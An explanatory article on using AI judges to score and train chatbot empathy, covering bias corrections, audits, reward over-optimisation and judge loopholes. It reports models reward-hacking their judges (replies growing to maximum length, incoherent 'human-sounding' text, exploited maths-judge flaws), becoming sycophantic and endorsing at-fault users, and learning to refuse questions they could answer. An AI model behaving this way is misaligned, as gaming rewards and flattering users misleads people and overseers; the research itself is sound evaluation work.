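Sometimes a developer wants to know what share of replies have some property, such as being harmful. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It uses the judge's sensitivity, the share of harmful replies that it flags, and its specificity, the share of harmless replies that it leaves alone:

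true share = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The judge in the earlier flagging example caught 90% of the harmful replies and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. When 2% of replies were harmful, it flagged 6.7%, more than three times the true share. The formula recovers the right answer:

(0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017 / 0.85 = 2%

However, this calculation assumes the error rates are known exactly. If the developer estimated the specificity from 200 harmless replies, the result would be 2% give or take about 3.5 percentage points, which is too imprecise to be useful for a harm this rare. Narrowing the margin to one point would take about 2,400 harmless replies with human ratings. Having people rate 750 random replies would give the same precision without an AI judge.

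Lee and colleagues calculated when the correction beats using the same number of human ratings alone. If half of the replies have the property, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity must be right about 85% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, was good enough. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

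The PPI++ correction also works for yes-or-no ratings. Chen, Lu and colleagues compared it with the Rogan–Gladen formula on Chatbot Arena votes, using 10% of the votes as the human sample and repeating the random split 1,000 times. The 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan–Gladen. An interval 0.96 wide covers almost every possible win rate. For some judges, the uncorrected intervals never contained the true rate.

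The older formula's one advantage is that it can reuse human ratings after the share of harmful replies changes. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, it stayed accurate when the human sample and the new batch had different shares, while the basic prediction-powered correction became biased. Reusing the ratings works only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. They may change if the new replies are longer or the harm in them is subtler.

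### Two chatbots with different inflation

Subtracting the same amount from every chatbot's score doesn't change their ranking, so a developer who measures the judge's inflation once and applies that correction to all of them can't fix a wrong ranking.

This happened with two of the models in MentalAlign-70k. The table shows their average empathy scores from the experts and from the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose overall inflation was 0.70.

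| Model that wrote the replies | Experts | AI judge | Judge minus 0.70 | Judge's inflation for this model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 3.82 | 4.78 | 4.08 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 7B | 4.25 | 4.67 | 3.97 | 0.42 |

The experts put DeepSeek-Qwen 0.43 ahead, but the judge put Claude 0.11 ahead, and Claude keeps that lead after the shared correction. Subtracting each model's own inflation restores the experts' order. (Some of the study's tables disagree about other scores, but for these two models with this judge, they match to within rounding.)

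The developer therefore needs a human sample for each chatbot. With 100 human-rated replies per model, correcting each model's scores separately would estimate DeepSeek-Qwen's lead to within about 0.25, enough to show which model was ahead. Detecting a lead of 0.10 would require over 600 human-rated replies per model.

Sharing one correction between models can also make a comparison less accurate than using the raw scores. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had AI judges mark two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. These are the results with Mistral Large as the judge.

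| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, one correction for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate corrections | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, separate corrections | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong answer much worse because its formula divides by Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, and dividing by a small J magnifies any mismatch between the models. Only PPI++ showed the correct model ahead with any confidence, and even its interval did not include the true lead of 4.8.

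Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them. A small difference doesn't prove that the models can safely share a correction. On mathematics questions, the two models were practically tied and the interval for their difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind the other model (interval 3.0 to 15.6). These were exam questions, not empathy ratings, but the formula would also divide by J if the AI were judging whether a reply dismisses someone's feelings.

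Each group of users needs its own correction for the same reason. If a company reports that its chatbot is equally empathic towards younger and older people, it needs human ratings of replies to both groups.

### Changes that require a new check

A correction applies to one judge, one prompt and one kind of reply. When any of these changes, the developer has to measure the differences between the AI and human scores again, but doesn't always need new human ratings.

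| What has changed | Can the old human ratings be reused? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's version or settings | Yes | Run the new judge on the human-rated replies and recalculate |
| The judge's prompt, with the same question and scale | Yes, if nobody used them to write the new prompt | Run the new prompt on the human-rated replies and recalculate |
| The question or scale | No, because people answered a different question | Collect new ratings under the new rubric |
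| The users or their language | Not for the new users | Have suitable raters score a random sample of the new conversations |
| The chatbot | Not for its new replies | Have people score a random sample of the new replies |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's two sets of results in Kumar and colleagues' study suggest that even a minor update to the judge may matter. Developers should request a dated version of the judge where the provider offers one, since a general model name may later refer to a different model.

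A new language changes both the replies and the people whose judgment counts. English-speaking raters can't supply the reference ratings for conversations in Japanese, and a translated rubric may not measure quite the same thing. Chen, Lu and colleagues leave corrections for new cultural or geographic settings to future work, so there is little basis for assuming an existing correction will work in a new language.

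When a chatbot is retrained, the judge's scores need to be checked against human ratings again, even if the judge hasn't changed. Human raters may score a better chatbot so close to 5 that the judge can inflate its scores only slightly, and the old correction would then subtract too much. The old check is even less reliable if the developer trained the chatbot on the judge's scores, because that training favours replies that the judge overrates.

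### A standing audit

Users may start bringing more serious problems to a chatbot, or a provider may update a model without changing its name. A developer can catch such unannounced changes by having people score a new random sample every month without seeing the AI judge's scores.

Suppose the original check used 200 replies and each monthly audit uses 100. With the same standard deviation of 0.85, the difference between the original inflation and the new one has a standard error of

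0.85 × √(1/200 + 1/100) = 0.10

Raising an alarm at 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.20 points, would give a false alarm in 5% of months. If the months are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. A limit of three standard errors, or about 0.31 points, cuts that yearly chance to about 3%. Slow drift could stay below this limit for a long time, so the developer should also pool the last few months and compare them with the original check.

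To find out what caused an alarm, the developer can keep 50 of the original replies, rescore them with the judge each month, and mix a few into the human raters' work. If the judge's scores on the old replies have moved, the judge has changed. If the human scores of these replies have moved, the raters have become stricter or more lenient. If neither has moved, the new conversations are probably different.

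At the speed and pay rates used earlier, each month's 100 ratings take two and a half hours and cost $30 with crowd raters or $750 with clinicians. A service that relies on the judge to catch rare harmful replies also needs the extra sample of suspicious replies described earlier.

### What to publish

Readers can't interpret an AI empathy score without knowing how the developer produced it. A report should include:

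- the judge's exact version, its settings, the date of the scoring and the full prompt, including any scored examples
- the rubric, who the human raters were, what they knew about the source of the replies, and how well they agreed with one another
- how the developer chose the human-rated replies, how many there were for each chatbot, and the individual ratings if privacy allows
- the raw and corrected averages, with the method of correction and an interval for every question and every group of users
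- for yes-or-no ratings, the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each chatbot, with intervals
- the date of the last human check and anything that has changed since

Under Fiedler's checklist, authors should also state what their intervals cover. Several replies to the same message aren't independent, so the developer should calculate the interval by resampling whole messages. An interval from three experts' ratings may also not account for the possibility that three other experts would have been stricter.

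For the GPT-4o example, the main result could read: "Average empathy was 3.96 out of 5 (95% interval 3.84 to 4.08), based on GPT-4o's scores for about 9,000 replies and expert ratings of a random 200. GPT-4o's uncorrected average was 4.78."

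## Training a model on an AI judge's empathy scores

The corrections in the previous section fix errors in an average score, but a model in training learns from the score of each reply. The model writes several replies to the same message, the AI judge scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The cycle then repeats with new replies. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from AI feedback. In the older version, people compare pairs of replies, and a reward model trained on their choices scores the replies.

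Suppose a model writes four replies, and the judge scores them 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1. GRPO, a common training procedure, compares each score with the group's average, here 0.5. Training then makes the first reply more likely, because it scored 0.3 above the average, and the last reply less likely, because it scored 0.4 below. If the judge had scored all four replies 0.1 too high, these differences would be the same, so the error would not affect training.

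An error that affects only some replies can change what the model learns. Suppose the judge adds 0.3 to the third reply because it opens with a stock phrase of sympathy. That reply now ties with the first at 0.8, the average rises to 0.575, and training reinforces the two replies equally. Most training procedures also penalise the model for drifting far from its original behaviour, which slows its learning of the stock phrase but doesn't stop it.

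Developers use AI feedback because training needs so many scores. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained each of their main models for 100 steps, with 128 simulated conversations per step. At a minute and a half per conversation, people would need 320 hours to read the 12,800 conversations for one model, and training would have to wait for their scores after every step.

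### From harmlessness to empathy

Anthropic introduced the method in *Constitutional AI* (2022) to make a chatbot less harmful. A model chose the better of two replies according to written principles, and its choices replaced human ones in training for harmlessness. People still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness.

Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google compared training on AI feedback with training on human feedback in *RLAIF* (2023). Human evaluators preferred summaries from the model trained on AI feedback to the starting model's 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the model trained on human feedback. When they compared the two trained models directly, they chose each about half the time.

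That result may not apply to empathy. Anyone can check a summary against the original text, and instructions for building a weapon are dangerous whoever asks for them. A supportive reply has no original to check against, and whether it works depends on the recipient, with whom the judge has no contact. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Echo-N1* that the same reply might seem intrusive to a reserved user and natural to an expressive one.

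### RLVER and the simulated user

In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) at Tencent tried to solve this by simulating the recipient. They had the language model DeepSeek-V3 play users with a personality, a problem and a hidden wish, such as to be listened to or to get useful advice. After each reply, DeepSeek-V3 wrote the character's private thoughts and updated an emotion score between 0 and 100. The final score, divided by 100, was the reward for the whole conversation.

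The researchers used 500 of these scenarios to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba. On 100 new scenarios, the best version's average emotion score was 79.2, up from 13.3 before training and close to the 82.4 of Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share of conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. The model's mathematics score fell only slightly, from 77.8 to 76.6.

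DeepSeek-V3 also played the users in the test, so some of the improvement may come from learning what DeepSeek-V3 rates highly. *PERM* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested a released RLVER model on EQ-Bench3, a test of emotional intelligence scored by a different AI judge. The model got 61.8 out of 100, while the original Qwen model got 60.1. The two tests' scales aren't equivalent, and the released model may not have been the best version, but a gain of 66 points with DeepSeek-V3's simulated users and under two on EQ-Bench3 suggests that much of what the model learned was specific to the simulator.

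The trained model also praised users more and showed more of what the Tencent team called deep empathy. That category includes personal remarks that agree with the user's view, so part of the increase may come from the model agreeing with users more often.

### Whether the score is verifiable

Wang and colleagues call RLVER's rewards "verifiable", a term borrowed from mathematics and programming, where a program can check a sum against the right answer or run a piece of code to see whether it works. With RLVER, anyone can check that the simulator gave a conversation 80 and read the reasons it generated, but there is no way to confirm that a real person in that situation would have felt that way.

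The score depends heavily on the simulator. When the researchers made the study's simulated test users more reserved and harder to please, the same trained model's score fell from 79.2 to 59.6. There is no right answer to check either score against, so "repeatable" would be a more accurate word than "verifiable".

Training with more demanding users didn't help either. The resulting model scored only 44.7 on the demanding test, perhaps because a weak model learns little from users who are rarely pleased.

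The Tencent team argues that its reward resists reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better. As evidence, it found that longer replies didn't account for the higher scores. That makes length an unlikely shortcut but doesn't rule out others, such as flattery.

*Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), however, calls empathetic dialogue "inherently non-verifiable" because it has no single right answer. It also criticises rubrics that keep the same priorities throughout a conversation, since a person may first need reassurance, then understanding and only later advice.

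Several newer projects make the test and the training signal even harder to separate. In *EIBench* (2026), the simulated user's final state is both the training reward and the evaluation score. *MICA* (2026) turns an existing evaluation framework into a training environment. After a model has trained on a test's scoring method, a high score on that test is weak evidence that people would find the model more empathic.

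*Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue* (2026) has a better design. DeepSeek-V3 plays and scores the users only in training, and other models do the automatic evaluation. Three annotators also rate conversations from 100 new scenarios without knowing which system produced them.

### PERM and the harmonic mean

PERM tries to stop a model from being good at one part of empathy while neglecting the rest. The model first writes an analysis of the person's feelings and then a reply. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini gives three scores, which the researchers convert to a scale from 0 to 1:

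- Resonation is how well the analysis understands the person's feelings, their causes and what the person needs.
- Expression is how well the reply conveys that understanding, with warmth and in natural language.
- Reception is how supported the person would probably feel.

The reward combines them with a harmonic mean:

3 / (1/resonation + 1/expression + 1/reception)

Suppose a reply gets 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2. The ordinary average is 0.60, but the harmonic mean is

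3 / (1.25 + 1.25 + 5) = 0.40

The low score pulls the reward down because dividing 1 by a small number gives a large one. Here it contributes 5 of the 7.5 in the denominator. Doubling the 0.2 to 0.4 would raise the reward to 0.60, while improving one of the 0.8s to 1 would raise it only to 0.41. The model therefore gains most by raising its lowest score.

The harmonic mean can't correct an error that affects all three scores. If GPT-4o-mini overrates a fawning reply and gives it 0.9 on all three, the reward is also 0.9.

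Wang and colleagues therefore added a fourth score, also from GPT-4o-mini, for whether the reply is clear, accurate and free of repetition and flattery. The reward is reduced by half the amount this score falls below 1, so a reply that scores 0.6 loses 0.2. Without this penalty, the trained model scored higher for warmth on EQ-Bench3 (13.1 rather than 12.7 out of 20) but lower overall (64.9 rather than 66.6 out of 100). With a weak penalty or none, the replies became ingratiating during training. The score differences are small, but they suggest that rewarding empathy scores alone can make a model warmer but less useful.

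Unlike RLVER, PERM also includes a blinded comparison by people. The 68 participants saw pairs of replies in random order and chose the one that better showed an understanding of the person's emotions and an effort to take care of them. The table gives the share of choices that favoured PERM.

| Source of the scenarios | Against the original model | Against the same model trained with a general-purpose reward model |
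|---|---|---|
| EmpatheticDialogues, the source of the training data | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| EQ-Bench3, more complex social situations | 68.8% | 66.7% |

The intervals are about 10 points either way. On scenarios like those used in training, people found PERM no more empathic than a model trained with a reward that wasn't designed for empathy. The paper's abstract reports a 70% preference, higher than all four of these results. PERM did reach 72.2% against the general reward model on EQ-Bench3 when participants chose the reply that better resolved the situation.

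### How Echo-N1's better-tested judges failed in training

Echo-N1 is a companion chatbot from the company NatureSelect, built on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Zhang and colleagues trained it with one reward for empathy and another for sounding human. For each reward, they tried different reward models, and the one with the higher test accuracy was worse to train on.

| Reward model | What it judged | Accuracy on the main test | Accuracy on the harder test | What happened in training |
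|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only | Sounding human | 90.8% | 90.6% | Natural-sounding replies that ignored logic |
| Reply and conversation | Sounding human | 89.5% | 31.3% | A better balance of naturalness and coherence |
| WorldPM, a numerical score | Empathy | 98.0% | 78.3% | Replies grew to the maximum length |
| Judge that reasons in writing | Empathy | 93.3% | 69.0% | Steady improvement in the reward |

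For human-likeness, the harder test contained machine-written texts that had fooled other AI judges. For empathy, it contained replies from an unfamiliar model.

The first reward model scored each reply for human-likeness without the conversation before it. "Haha, no way, tell me everything!" sounds human, and it would get the same score whether the person had just announced an engagement or a death. The model being trained could therefore earn the reward without making sense. This is over-optimisation, in which the judge's score keeps rising after the quality it stands for has stopped improving. An empathy judge given only the reply would have the same weakness.

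WorldPM failed because the better answers in its training data were usually longer, so it learned to reward length. Comparing each reply with a fixed reference answer delayed the failure from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000. Giving a yes-or-no reward instead of a graded one also delayed it.

Prompting a general chatbot to judge human-likeness had failed too. One output from that training was a repetitive speech that ended "you, you, you". Gemini 2.5 Pro rated it human with 95% confidence and attributed the repetition to overflowing emotion.

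A developer choosing a judge for training should compare the candidates' test accuracy, but also run a short trial with each one and have people read the results. Test accuracy may still be useful, since the evidence against it comes from only two pairs of reward models at one company.

Echo-N1's evaluation relied mostly on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had also written the reference answers the model had to beat. Echo-N1 succeeded in 14 of 30 simulated conversations, while the original Qwen model succeeded in none. Although Echo-N1 was trained to be empathic, in the same evaluation it did better at helping users rethink their problems than at responding to their feelings.

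### Who checked the results

| System | Source of the reward | Evaluation | Blinded humans | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVER | DeepSeek-V3 playing the user | DeepSeek-V3 playing new users, plus AI ratings of five skills | No | Emotion score rose from 13.3 to 79.2 |
| PERM | Four scores from GPT-4o-mini | AI-judged benchmarks and a comparison by people | Yes, 68 observers | EQ-Bench3 score rose from 60.1 to 66.6; people preferred it for empathy 50% to 69% of the time |
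| Echo-N1 | Trained judges of empathy and human-likeness | Gemini 2.5 Pro and three other models | None in the reported results | Succeeded in 14 of 30 simulated conversations, up from none |

All three systems learned to score higher with AI judges. The only human evidence in the table comes from PERM's observers, and it shows a more modest improvement than the AI scores do. None of the three studies had people rate replies to their own messages.

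### Users who want to hear that they are right

A model that learns from users' reactions may also learn to tell people what they want to hear. To test this, Zhang and colleagues retrained the same Qwen model with RLVER's scenarios in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, changing only the share of simulated users who privately wanted validation.

They put that share at 24.6% in RLVER's original mix, which matches 123 of the 500 scenarios. Those are apparently the 66 users who want to hear that they aren't at fault and the 57 who want praise for what they did.

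The researchers then gave the trained models 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had voted that half the posters were in the wrong. Two AI judges marked whether each reply told the poster they weren't in the wrong without naming any fault. On the replies where two human annotators agreed, both judges matched them at least 96% of the time.

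Before training, the model endorsed 34% of the at-fault posters. Training without any validation-seekers left that rate at 34% to 36%. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers raised the endorsement rate by 3.1 points according to one judge and 4.4 according to the other.

Asking for honesty barely limited the rise in endorsement of at-fault posters. Endorsement rose by 11.1 points among those who asked to be told if they were wrong and by 12.7 points among those who made no request. The model still distinguished the two groups as well as before, but it endorsed both more often. During training, it had no information about which users wanted validation, so it gave more to everyone.

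The problem persisted with a seemingly neutral judge. In another test, the researchers replaced the emotion score with an AI rating of the whole conversation. The judge wasn't given the user's hidden wish, and its rubric didn't mention agreement. Among at-fault posters who asked for honesty, endorsement was 13.1 points higher with 50% validation-seekers than with none. The difference was 17.4 points under the emotion score. The conversation showed how pleased the simulated user was, which probably influenced the judge's rating.

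Standard tests did not detect the change. EQ-Bench3 scores did not vary consistently with the share of validation-seekers, and scores on existing measures of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) barely changed for the Qwen models. A developer needs a test that separates people who are at fault from people who aren't, and includes some who ask for the truth.

The main experiments used one small model and one family of simulated users, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Five of the six released empathy-trained models that the researchers could use were also more likely than their original versions to endorse at-fault posters who asked for honesty. Those models differed from the originals in many ways, so the comparison can't show that the mix of users was the cause.

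### Human approval has blind spots too

Replacing the AI judge with people wouldn't necessarily prevent this. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and it began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company wrote that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

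The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because the company had changed several things at once, the episode doesn't show how much the new reward contributed.

Automatic evaluations of the update looked good, and users in small trials seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company released the update.

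Those thumbs came from real recipients, but someone who enjoys being told they were right may reward a reply that makes a quarrel worse. Paid lay raters aren't a dependable safeguard either, since those in Chi and colleagues' study often failed to notice endorsement. The Echo-N1 team also cautions that annotators tend to reward what they would like to hear themselves.

The best argument for AI feedback on empathy is that a developer can give an AI judge a written definition of endorsement, check its scores against those of trained raters, as Chi and colleagues did, and use it on every conversation. This is hard to do with thumbs-up ratings. But a single judge repeats its mistakes across all 12,800 conversations, whereas the individual quirks of many human raters partly cancel out.

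### The cost of warmth

Training a model to be warmer can make it less accurate, even when no AI judge supplies a reward. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher trained five models to imitate warmer versions of existing chatbot replies. They then asked the models questions with checkable answers, including questions about general knowledge, medicine and false claims.

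The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. When the user's message expressed sadness, the gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. The warm models were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief. Models trained in the same way to be colder had no comparable rise in errors, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the warm models' higher error rate.

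The warm models mostly kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so RLVER's nearly unchanged mathematics score is not much reassurance. A mathematics test doesn't include messages from upset people with mistaken beliefs, such as someone who is exhausted, frightened and sure that leftover antibiotics will cure their cold. A developer who trains for empathy should test the model on such messages and score the accuracy of its replies separately from their kindness.

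### Teaching people with an AI coach

Researchers can also use an AI judge's standard of good support to teach people. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment with 968 Americans, some participants received personalised feedback from an AI coach on how to express empathy, others watched video lessons, and a control group got neither. The coached participants' messages moved closer to the Lend an Ear standard than those of either other group, with more of the helpful behaviours and fewer of the unwanted ones.

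GPT-4o did the scoring, so the higher scores show that the coach taught people to write in the way that the judge rewards. As with RLVER, we can't tell from them whether anyone would feel better supported.

The human evidence is indirect. A group of 150 people checked the AI judge's ranking, and participants could recognise replies that met the expert criteria, which makes it more likely that people would notice the improvement. But every participant was comforting an AI partner, so no real recipient could say whether the coaching had helped. A direct test would pair coached and uncoached people with someone who has a real problem, then ask that person how well understood they felt, without telling them who had been coached.

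## How a judge's blind spots reach the trained model

Over-optimisation, the problem that made Echo-N1's replies grow to the maximum length, usually follows a period of real improvement. The judge rates most of the model's early replies correctly, but as training continues, the model produces more replies that the judge overrates. A developer needs to know how long training can safely continue and which of the judge's errors the model will learn.

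### Where quality peaks

Tracking real quality during training would take a huge number of human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided this by using a large reward model in place of human raters. They treated its scores as the truth, trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of replies, and optimised a GPT-3 model against the smaller ones.

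In the simplest method, the model writes n replies to a message and the developer keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. The larger n is, the further the chosen replies move from the model's ordinary ones. The usual measure of this distance, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

using natural logarithms. If d is the square root of KL, the gain in true score followed the formula

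gain = d × (α − β × d)

The number α sets how quickly quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the reward model's errors then lower it. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The table shows an invented example with α = 1 and β = 0.25, where the gain peaks at d = 2.

| Replies to choose from | KL | d | Gain in true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
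| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Here, keeping the best of 60,000 replies gives a worse result than keeping the best of ten. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 replies, then confirmed its predictions for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, they replaced β × d with β × log d, which makes quality peak later and fall more slowly.

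Random noise in the scores would not cause the fall. If half the variance in a judge's scores is noise and the scores follow a bell curve, a reply the judge scores 2 points above average is really about 1 point above average, so choosing it still helps. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to replies unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may be better only up to a point. A consistent preference for one kind of reply is therefore more dangerous in training than the same amount of random error.

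*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement-learning formula for these curves also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's choices as a stand-in for true quality. Correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, found that the peak rises with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but raises that square root by only 40%, from 2.53 to 3.55. The distance a developer can safely move from the original model also grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

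Aouad and colleagues again used a large reward model as the truth, and they selected or reweighted existing replies instead of training a model on the scores. Their result also doesn't apply directly to a judge built only by prompting, which has no training comparisons to count. The curves are a reason to expect a peak, but a developer can't use them to predict where it will be for an empathy judge.

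### Twelve verdicts among 750 questions

A curve of average quality also doesn't show which replies got worse. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied this in 814 training runs on factual questions. They trained two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to give a short answer or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 otherwise, while "I don't know" always earned 0.5. Answering therefore had the higher expected score only when the grader was more likely than not to accept the answer.

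The graders included an answer key, five AI judges about the same size as the trained models, and a much stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5. At their default settings, the smaller judges accepted many wrong answers, and a model trained with such a judge answered almost everything. The researchers therefore made the judges stricter. At the strictest setting, the judge Qwen3.5-9B accepted an answer only if it estimated a probability above 0.98 that the answer was correct.

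One set of 750 training questions included 17 about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. Llama answered 12 of these correctly, but the strict Qwen judge rejected 11 of the 12 answers. Before training, Llama could also name the capitals of 187 former states that did not appear in the training questions. After training, it said "I don't know" to 98% of these, but still answered 99% of the questions about present-day countries that it could answer before. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right capital in 94% of the cases it had refused, so training had taught it to refuse these questions without erasing its knowledge of the answers.

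Strictness alone explains part of the loss. When the researchers rejected right answers at random until the model said "I don't know" equally often, Llama lost about half of the former-state capitals. To isolate the effect of the twelve verdicts, they copied a judge's verdicts at a more lenient setting, which accepted as many answers as the answer key, and changed only those twelve. Llama refused 5% of the former-state capitals it had known when all twelve were accepted, and 90% when all twelve were rejected. They trained three models each way, and refusals ranged from 0% to 13% in the first group and from 79% to 100% in the second.

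Rejecting only some of the twelve could be enough. In a similar experiment at the strict setting, Llama refused 31% of these capitals with none of the twelve rejected, 85% with four rejected and 97% with all twelve rejected. Qwen was less sensitive, refusing 15%, 41% and 76%.

Training also exaggerated differences in the judges' errors. The strict OLMo judge rejected 84% of Llama's right answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. After training with this judge, Llama refused 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day ones. So a judge that is wrong more often about one kind of question can produce a model that rarely answers that kind. But a model can also refuse far less often than its judge errs. At the lenient setting, the same judge rejected 44% of the right answers about former states, but the trained Llama refused only 7% of those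 questions.

### Which errors spread

Most of the judges' errors on single answers had almost no effect on how the model answered new questions, although the model often memorised the wrong answers they rewarded. A judge rewarded wrong answers from the model trained with it more often than other judges did, by 34 percentage points on training questions but only 3 points on new ones.

The grading errors that spread to new questions depended on a recognisable feature of the question or on the form of the answer. When the grader rewarded long answers, the model gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. Many of the errors that matter in empathy ratings are of this kind, such as a preference for long answers, stock phrases or agreement.

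The lost category did not show up in the usual summary figures. Models trained with strict judges refused 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for models trained with random rejections of similar strictness. The judges changed which questions the models refused, but not how many. In the lenient experiment with the twelve verdicts, Llama said "I don't know" to 6% to 8% of ordinary test questions, whether or not it had lost the former states.

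A majority vote of all five judges didn't help either. It separated right answers from wrong ones better than any single judge did, but at the strict setting it still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve training answers. The trained models refused 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the former-state capitals. The judges came from different developers but often made the same mistakes. When one of the four main judges rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time.

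Besides right answers involving former states, the judges had rejected many right answers to questions of the form "In what country is X?". Models trained with the strict judges refused 83% of new questions of this kind that Llama had answered correctly and consistently. Models trained with random rejections refused 42% of them, and models trained with the answer key refused 3%.

### The flaw that training finds first

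A judge can also make the opposite error and accept bad answers. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether a developer can predict which of these errors a model will exploit. They trained a small Qwen model on maths problems, with an AI judge as the only source of reward. Such judges sometimes accept replies that contain no mathematics, and the researchers studied 14 known kinds of these replies.

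Before training, they measured how often each judge accepted each kind of reply. The model almost never wrote such replies on its own, so they added some to an earlier stage of its training, in amounts that didn't depend on how often the judge accepted them. Then they calculated how many times each flaw would earn a reward in one training step of 256 replies:

256 × share of the model's replies with the flaw × share of those that the judge accepts

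A flaw took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first to take hold was the flaw with the highest product of the judge's acceptance rate and the model's production rate. The flaw that the judge accepted most often took hold first in six of these runs, and the flaw that the model produced most often did so in two. In five, the first flaw to take hold ranked highest on neither measure.

Training can only reinforce a reply that the model writes and the judge rewards. How soon a flaw takes hold can therefore be predicted from the product of two rates: how often the model writes replies with that flaw, and how often the judge rewards them. The flaws collected between 234 and 804 rewarded replies before taking hold, and a flaw with twice the product reaches the same number in about half the time.

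Whether the model learns a flaw also depends on the judge's leniency and the problem's difficulty. Training reinforces a flaw only if the judge accepts replies containing it more often than the model's other replies to the same problem. Flaws became established only on hard problems, where the exploitable judges accepted 19% to 23% of all replies. Because they rejected most other replies, training strongly reinforced the flawed ones they accepted. On easy problems, these judges accepted 61% to 67% of replies, and the same flaw got less than half as much reinforcement.

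The product also predicts only the first flaw to take hold. Once that flaw appears in most replies, a second can replace it if the judge accepts the second more often and the model still occasionally produces it. Counting the additional experiments, a second flaw took hold in six of the runs, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first.

A judge's accuracy on the model's genuine answers poorly predicted whether models would exploit it in training. One judge was 97.9% accurate, but models exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. They exploited its predecessor, which was 93.3% accurate, in only one of three.

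### The same arithmetic for an empathy judge

Suppose a support chatbot agrees too readily with the person's account in 30% of its replies, and the judge gives 80% of those a passing score. Another 2% of its replies consist of an empty stock phrase, and the judge passes 95% of them. The expected numbers of rewarded replies in a batch of 256 are

over-agreement: 256 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 61

stock phrase: 256 × 0.02 × 0.95 = 5

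Over-agreement would earn about twelve times as many rewards as the stock phrase, so it would probably spread first. But a developer who looked only at how often each one fooled the judge would fix the stock phrase first.

This assumes that the judge passes fewer than 80% of all replies. If it passes 85%, over-agreeing replies pass less often than average, and training should make them less common. Replies with the stock phrase still pass more often than average, so the phrase could spread slowly. AI judges have often scored empathy generously, so a developer should compare the scores of flawed replies with the scores of the model's other replies.

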